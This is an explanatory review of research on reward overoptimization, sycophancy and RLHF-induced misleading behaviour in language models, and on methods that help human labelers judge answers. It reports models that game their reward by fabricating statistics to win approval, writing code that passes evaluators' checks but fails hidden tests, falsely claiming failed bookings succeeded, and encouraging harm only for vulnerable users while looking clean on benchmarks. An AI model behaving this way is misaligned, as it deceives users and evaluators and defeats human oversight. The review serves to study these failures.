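When a policy exploits a reward model's errors, its reward can keep rising while its answers get worse, a problem researchers call reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed more labels than they could afford from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those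 labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, its path followed a simple formula:

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient a reflects the early gains, and b reflects the later decline. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and at a higher value. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it did not raise the gold reward at any distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

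Random noise alone doesn't necessarily make the gold reward decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. A decline can occur when optimization steers the model toward answers that the reward model overrates. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it was trained on but not of very long ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that flawed rewards can also produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement.

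*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model, trained with GRPO, whose accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points while its proxy reward rose. Its answers grew by 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller held-out set had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the model's KL divergence from the reference model was still below 0.01. A model can therefore be overoptimized even while it stays close to the reference model.

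Fresh labels help with this problem. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds b · d · log k to the gold reward, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

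But Gao and colleagues treated the labels as the truth, and they acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between labels and what people want. The amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe starts with that mismatch, so retraining on fresh labels from the same people would not remove it.

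## What happens when labelers lack the time to check hard answers?

Labelers who have a few minutes to judge an answer that takes much longer to check will accept many wrong answers, and preference training can make them more convincing. The main evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who had people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. A reanalysis has since found serious problems in how they trained some of these models, so their results are better evidence that this can happen than of how much it happens in ordinary RLHF.

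### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues needed tasks with gold labels so they could count people's mistakes. The first task used questions about long passages from a dataset called QuALITY. The passages average about 5,000 tokens and take roughly a quarter of an hour to read, but evaluators had three minutes. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was right.

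The second task was to write Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The gold label depended on all of the benchmark's unit tests, an average of 34 per problem.

The researchers started with two 7-billion-parameter models that had already gone through SFT and trained them with PPO. For questions, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they simulated them with the two simplest unit tests. They based this on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The simulated reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators did with one another (0.59 against 0.63),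 and better than the gold label did (0.49).

To judge answers to questions, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those who did badly, especially by agreeing blindly with the model. To judge programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students experienced in Python, and kept 10. They paid $3 for a correct judgment on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, which came to $30 to $60 an hour. Even the lower payment is more than twice the highest price that Liu and colleagues estimated for a preference label.

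### More approval, but no more correct answers

The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
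| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behavior, reports that correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward.

The last column of the table gives what Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per setup, so the increase means the wrong answers had become more convincing. If each answer received one judgment, chance would typically move the difference by about seven points, well below the 18 to 24 points observed.

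After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two answers. The exact rate depends partly on a scoring rule that treated "unsure" as rejecting the model's answer, but an error rate above chance still suggests systematic label error.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. The statistical evidence is weakest for programs, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Evaluators tried as hard with the trained model as with the original. On questions they used the full three minutes for both, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more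 tests.

The trained models had become better at supplying what evaluators looked for. One question was what would happen if funds moved to open-access journals. The original model gave a general argument for its answer. The trained model gave the same answer but supported it with fabricated statistics on what open access would add to the British and American economies, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

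After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, but they handled the simple cases that evaluators tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

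Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, but the bonus scheme for programs makes stated confidence hard to interpret. A correct verdict earned $9 if the evaluator claimed to be certain and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" always earned $2. Claiming certainty therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above one in six, which is true even for someone who picks a verdict by tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues discouraged "unsure" on purpose and warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. Correctly approving a program earned the same as correctly rejecting one, so the scheme is less of a problem for the results in the table.

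### Training on gold labels instead

To test whether reinforcement learning makes answers more persuasive regardless of what it rewards, Wen and colleagues trained other models with the gold labels as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were the main cause of the earlier increase.

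The comparison is harder to interpret for questions than for programs. The gold reward for questions depended only on which answer the model picked, so training did not reward it for arguing well. Evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". A developer who relied on the evaluators' approval would have undervalued the more accurate model.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because Wen and colleagues never varied the three-minute limit. That limit applied only to the evaluators who judged the finished models. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The results show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry, but not how much more time would have helped.

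### Missing text in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and first reran its question-answering code with the general reward. As in the original work, the reward rose and correctness fell slightly. But their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The SFT model supplied with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

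Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing information. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut ones no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, but it could still earn a higher reward by arguing more convincingly.

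Readers of the original paper could easily miss this. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so the omission looks like shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, training on the general reward raised correctness from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment correctness had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

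Their reanalysis also has gaps, since they retrained models in only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Their new prompts also describe a system that marks which quotations appear in the passage, so access to the full text may not be the only reason for the improvement.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the new model and prompts. Correctness stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they write that the pattern was "entirely due" to it. This setup may also have had a problem that their test would miss. If the reward rises while correctness stays near chance, the model's arguments may still be getting more persuasive, and checking that would take another study with people.

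This critique applies less to the programming result, but that experiment had other limitations. The training code limited both prompts and programs to 384 tokens, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The experiment also relied on a simulated reward and ten evaluators.

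### How strong is the evidence?

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They call their work a model organism, a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, but that they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded a model to deceive people. They point out that common reinforcement-learning software cuts long inputs short. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

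This last comparison is weak because a person with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation. The original paper also described its training as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with studies that use unusual methods to induce misleading behavior. Other researchers accepted that description. *The Policy Cliff*, for instance, treats the result as compelling evidence that RLHF can shift a model toward persuasive falsehoods. A commenter on the forum post objects that they, like the researchers citing the paper, had not understood it as a study of a model organism.

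Chandna and colleagues agree with Wen and colleagues that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the reported effects are probably much larger than a normal setup would produce. Their criticism is convincing for the question-answering task. The experiment supports the narrower claim that when a reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones, training can produce errors that fool capable people who are paid to find them. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems, since Wen and colleagues tested small models on two tasks and asked only whether each answer was right.

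### Dishonesty or persuasive error?

Wen and colleagues measured whether answers were correct and whether people believed them, but not what the models represented as true. A model that has seen less than a tenth of a passage may not represent any answer as true, so a wrong answer need not contradict anything it represents. Selection alone could produce the effect, because the policy generates many arguments, and training makes those with an impressive quotation more common when they receive more reward.

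Presenting a guess as a proven conclusion or fabricating a quotation misleads the reader, so such answers are dishonest even when the model doesn't intend to deceive. The researchers also found that a probe that works well on deliberately planted flaws did little better than chance on these unintended misleading answers. The models may not have represented the answers as false, or the probe may not have transferred to this kind of error.

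Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the model has the relevant facts. A shopping assistant sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices. The researchers varied the table's information on whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

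| What the table says about the feature | Model claims the product has it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row resembles a case where a model guesses after seeing only part of a passage. The last row is stronger evidence of dishonesty, because the model contradicts information it has been given. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

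They describe this as bullshit in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, meaning speech that is indifferent to truth, and they measure it with an index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − | r |

Here r is the correlation between how probable the model considers a statement and whether it asserts it. A sincere model has an r close to 1, and a model that systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes has an r close to −1. Both score near 0 on the index, while a model whose claims don't depend on its beliefs scores near 1. A model like this can still assert what it represents as false, so it can be dishonest without planning to deceive.

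The percentages come from one small model, and an AI judge classified its claims. The training also rewarded customers' initial satisfaction, which is particularly easy to win by telling them that the cheapest product has everything, even if it doesn't.

Preference training doesn't necessarily increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies faking, in which a model gives an answer to a harmful request that only appears to help. Across six public models trained with SFT or DPO, the DPO models faked slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and pretending to help with a harmful request is quite different from persuading a labeler that a wrong answer is right.

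## What happens when users supply the labels?

A company with a popular chatbot can collect labels from its users for almost nothing. In April 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If one in a thousand rated one answer a week, OpenAI would get 500,000 labels a week, about five times as many as the Skywork dataset's paid labelers produced in nine months.

Like visitors to Chatbot Arena, these users may not know enough to notice a false answer. Someone who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and reads "Yes" may well click thumbs-up. A thumbs rating also covers only one answer, so the user has no correct answer to compare it with, as a paid labeler would.

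### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI soon published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the decision to launch.

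OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

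A simple calculation shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer, while the user signal scores the agreeing answer 1 higher. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the combined reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for correcting by:

w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5

At w = 20%, agreeing earns 0.2 less reward than correcting, and at w = 50% it earns 0.25 more. If the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 3% of the time at w = 20% and 75% of the time at w = 50%. These numbers are illustrative, since neither explanation gives the actual weights.

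Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. The results of its automated tests were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

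The trial measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. A model trained to win users' approval should do well on these measures whether or not its answers are honest, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward signal.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised several changes:

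- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if user trials looked good.
- Testers' impressions would count for more, and some updates would go first to users who volunteered to try them.
- It would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so its two explanations can't show whether the promised changes worked. The explanations also don't establish how much of the problem came from thumbs ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. It reports no comparison with a model trained without the ratings.

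### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compares models before and after training on user feedback. The researchers simulated the users because repeatedly deploying harmful models to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Another AI model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. In each training round, Llama responded to users simulated by AI models, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained Llama with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need preference pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

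| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

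The harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. Training also increased it in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking setting is the clearest evidence of dishonesty, because the model received the error message and then claimed success.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that information.

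A model can learn to give harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users, even when they make up just 2% of users. Suppose such encouragement earns 1 point more than good advice from vulnerable users and 1 point less from everyone else. If the model can't tell the groups apart, encouraging harm loses it 0.96 points on average, so training discourages it. If the prompt reveals the user's group, the model can gain a point with each vulnerable user and lose nothing with the others by giving them good advice. A developer who then read 100 random conversations would see about two with vulnerable users.

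Standard tests can miss the problem for the same reason. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in preference data meant to make models safer, including HH-RLHF. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, although it improved benchmark scores. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which it judged the model's behavior harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

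The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. The researchers prompted the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce this effect. That is plausible for therapy-like conversations, the only setting in which they tested small minorities.

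### What a satisfied customer may have missed

Immediate ratings can also be unreliable because a customer may rate an assistant before finding out whether its claims were true. Liang and colleagues studied this problem in a shopping assistant. RLHF made the assistant far more likely to claim features that a product lacked, yet more than 80% of its answers then received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. The Bullshit Index, which rises as a model's claims depend less on its beliefs, went up by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1.

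The assistant also misled customers with true statements, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. This practice, called paltering, increased by 57.8%, and claims without evidence increased by 55.6%.

The researchers estimated the harm of each kind of misleading language by relating it to the value of what people chose after talking to the assistant. Before RLHF, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 on their scale, similar to the 0.58 drop for unsupported claims. After RLHF, the drop was 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for unsupported claims. Because paltering misleads with true statements, a developer who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss the most harmful kind of misleading language in the trained model.

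The size of the increase depends on the task. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, each form of misleading language rose by only about 8% to 10%. The AI judge that counted these cases matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the human judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

The shop was virtual, so its ratings are weaker evidence about customers who spend their own money and live with what they buy. Ratings collected after people know how a purchase turned out would be less vulnerable to this kind of deception.

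### How real people rate flattering advice

Real people also prefer answers that take their side, even when those answers seem to worsen their judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each participant had a personal conflict and received advice that either affirmed what they had done or did not.

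In the first two experiments, participants read about conflicts from an online forum and imagined being the person whom forum members had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how participants who received affirming advice differed from those who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
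|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In all three experiments, people who received affirming advice rated it as higher quality, trusted its source more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither the advice's tone nor whether it was labeled as AI-written significantly changed how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, so telling users that an AI wrote the advice probably won't protect them. Affirming advice had a larger effect on participants who saw its source as objective.

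An exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests one reason. The affirming answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Users can easily miss this omission, especially when they see only one kind of answer, as each participant did and as users who click thumbs-up usually do.

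The experiments compare affirming advice with advice that does not affirm the user, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model on the participants' ratings or test whether the advice contradicted what a model represented as true. Their experiments provide good evidence that real users would reward affirming advice, and the GPT-4o update is a plausible example of what happens when a company trains on such rewards.

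### Do people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. They reason that labelers favor answers that match their beliefs. A user who states a misconception presumably believes it, while an independent labeler may not.

Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer over a correction 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If 20% of independent labelers share the misconception, independent labelers as a group choose the agreeing answer in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of comparisons. The users who wrote the prompts all hold the misconception, so they choose it in 80%. The bias statistic B is log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41 for independent labelers, so weak optimization makes the model less sycophantic. For the users,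 B is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so training makes the model more sycophantic.

Independent labelers help less when a misconception is common. If 90% of them believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they choose the false answer 75% of the time, almost as often as the users do.

Williams and colleagues suggest another reason to separate the roles of user and labeler. When users rate the answers, the model can use their messages to tailor its flattery to each of them. It usually has no information about an independent labeler, so it can only learn tricks that work on labelers in general.

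Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote on answers to their own questions, strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. This result fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets they compared also differ in prompts, models and instructions.

A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to different people:

1. Collect prompts in which real users state false beliefs, and write one agreeing answer and one correction for each.
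2. Have each prompt's author choose between the answers, and have independent labelers judge the same pair.
3. Ask the independent labelers beforehand, in neutral terms, whether they hold the belief.
4. Compare B for authors, for independent labelers who share the belief, and for those who don't.
5. Train one model on the authors' labels and another on the independent labels, with the same settings, and compare how often each agrees with false beliefs.

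The third step helps distinguish two reasons authors may prefer answers that agree with them. If they choose the agreeing answer about as often as independent labelers who share their belief, the belief explains the preference. If they choose it more often, they may also dislike being corrected. With 400 pairs judged once by each group, chance would typically change the difference between two groups' choices by at most about 3.5 percentage points, so an effect as large as the one in the example would be easy to see.

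### Estimating how reliable each user is

Discarding only the careless user labels would preserve most of the savings. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to do this without checking users' labels individually. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li would have a stronger model write one answer and a weaker model write the other. A careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each about half the time.

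They describe each user with an attentiveness score η, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention:

P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the rate at which fully attentive users choose A. If μ is 70%, a user with η = 1 chooses A 70% of the time, and a user with η = 0.2 chooses it 54% of the time. After 20 votes, chance typically moves a user's rate by about 11 percentage points, so the two users are hard to tell apart. After 100 votes, chance moves the rate by about 5 points, and the difference becomes clearer.

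The expectation-maximization algorithm estimates the scores. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, uses each person's votes to estimate their score, updates the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The developer then trains only on labels from users above a chosen score. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

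We can't estimate both η and μ from votes alone. A user who chooses A 60% of the time may be fully attentive (η = 1) when μ is 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) when μ is 100%. Cai and Li therefore suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to estimate μ. With 50 examples, that estimate would typically be off by about seven percentage points, a large error when μ is only 60%.

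The method can't correct errors that users share, because it defines a perfect labeler as someone whose choices match the preferences of the whole population. If 62% of people would choose the myth about the Great Wall, a perfectly attentive user also has a 62% chance of choosing it. The filter may also remove users whose judgment is better than the majority's. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes partly by flattering people, and a user who dislikes flattery chooses A only half the time. That user gets a score near zero, as would someone who clicks at random.

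Removing random clicks can also strengthen a shared error. If half of all users click at random and the rest choose the myth 62% of the time, the myth wins 56% of the votes, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.24 in its favor. Filtering out every random click raises the myth's share to 62% and the gap to 0.49. If the reference model affirms the myth 20% of the time, training at β = 0.25 would raise that rate to roughly 40% without the filter and 65% with it.

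## Do better-equipped human labelers make models more honest?

Filtering out careless labelers doesn't help the others recognize a false answer. A developer can help them by paying for more expertise or time, showing them sources, having AI models criticize or debate an answer, or collecting feedback after people have seen the consequences. In some settings, these methods make judgments more accurate. It is less clear whether a model trained on those judgments becomes more honest, because few researchers have checked. Apart from early work on quoted sources, only two of the experiments below trained a model on improved feedback and then examined its answers, and both used feedback from AI models instead of people.

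### Can non-experts with help match experts?

Methods for helping labelers are hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, because there are no gold labels to compare with. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, which uses tasks where the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, non-experts supervise a model using the method under test, and researchers compare the result with that of expert supervision. If non-experts judge 60% of answers correctly alone and 75% with help, while experts judge 90% correctly, the method closes half of the gap.

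In an early test of this kind, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with the help of a chatbot. Together they did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest the improvement may have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. That strategy can work without anyone catching the model's errors, but it stops working once the model can answer every question the labeler can.

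Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the chatbot, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer. Each question took about seven minutes, or roughly £2 at the study's rate of pay.

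Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, although their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. The experiment measured only the accuracy of judgments.

### Expertise, practice and time

Hiring experts is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge, where a developer can afford their pay. But some questions go beyond any one expert's field. A cardiologist may not know the right diagnosis but can rule out a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses partial judgments of this kind, called complementary labels, to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose each question has K options, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones, with each wrong option equally likely. If the system picks the ruled-out option in a share m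 of the questions, then:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) · m

The method estimates the system's accuracy, which is 70% with four options and m at 10%, but it doesn't measure honesty. Any chance error in m is tripled in the accuracy estimate, so an equally precise estimate takes about four times as many complementary labels as complete ones. In this example, complementary labels save money only if each costs less than about a quarter as much as a complete label.

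Practice also seems to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. The participants came from an online platform and weren't selected for fact-checking ability. In the first round, individual ratings matched the gold labels 75.1% of the time. In a later round, when the same pool had more practice, unassisted ratings matched 82.7%.

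Part of this gain may come from labelers working more slowly. They made about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and 13 in the later one, although the second figure includes groups that also had AI output to read. At $31 an hour, the average pay for an AI trainer, the slower pace would raise the cost of a rating from $1.23 to $2.38.

More time for research doesn't always lead to better judgments. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who read long GPT-4 answers and then researched the claims online became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In the Skywork dataset, by contrast, labelers with search engines produced a better reward model. Those labelers also had training and detailed checking rules, so knowing how to use a search engine may matter more than having access to one.

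### Sources without a verdict

Labelers can check a claim faster if the answer comes with a source. In an early example, *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI used contractors' demonstrations and comparisons of answers to train a model to search the web and cite passages that supported its answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also supported its answers with quotations. Labelers could then check whether a passage supported a claim instead of researching the claim themselves. But the models selected the passages, so they could leave out those that contradicted their answers. Both projects trained models on people's judgments, but neither tested whether the models' answers matched what the models represented as true.

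Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work are useful to people. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. For the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, different groups saw different parts of this output.

Only the version with search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised the average person's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did no significant harm when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. These effects canceled out, so showing the verdict produced no significant gain overall.

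In the later round, when people had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them significantly less accurate than people with no help. A developer who tests an aid on new labelers may therefore keep paying for it after it no longer improves accuracy.

### Splitting the work between people and AI

Using people only where the AI's confidence is low takes less human time. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They accepted that verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of several people for the remaining 280 sentences. The hours in the table are estimates based on 5.5 ratings per sentence and the pace at which people worked.

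| Who decides | Accuracy | Sentences people rate | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.6% | 1,918 | about 420 |
| AI | 87.7% | 0 | 0 |
| AI, with people where it is unsure | 89.3% | 280 | about 60 |
| AI, with people who see quotations where it is unsure | 91.3% | 280 | about 105 |

Compared with using the AI alone, people without help corrected about 31 more labels than they made wrong, which took two hours of work per label gained. People with quotations gained about 69 labels, at an hour and a half each. Using quotations was slower overall but took less work per label gained, although practice could explain some of this advantage. Participants from earlier rounds could take part in the round with quotations, and in the later round, people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same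 sentences, so a new set might show a smaller gain.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study with Jain as corresponding author, found that these gains don't carry over reliably to other tasks. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and whether a model was being deceptive. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

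Because people and Sonnet made different mistakes, a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have been right 78% of the time. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, but none of the methods the researchers tried could reliably identify those questions. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

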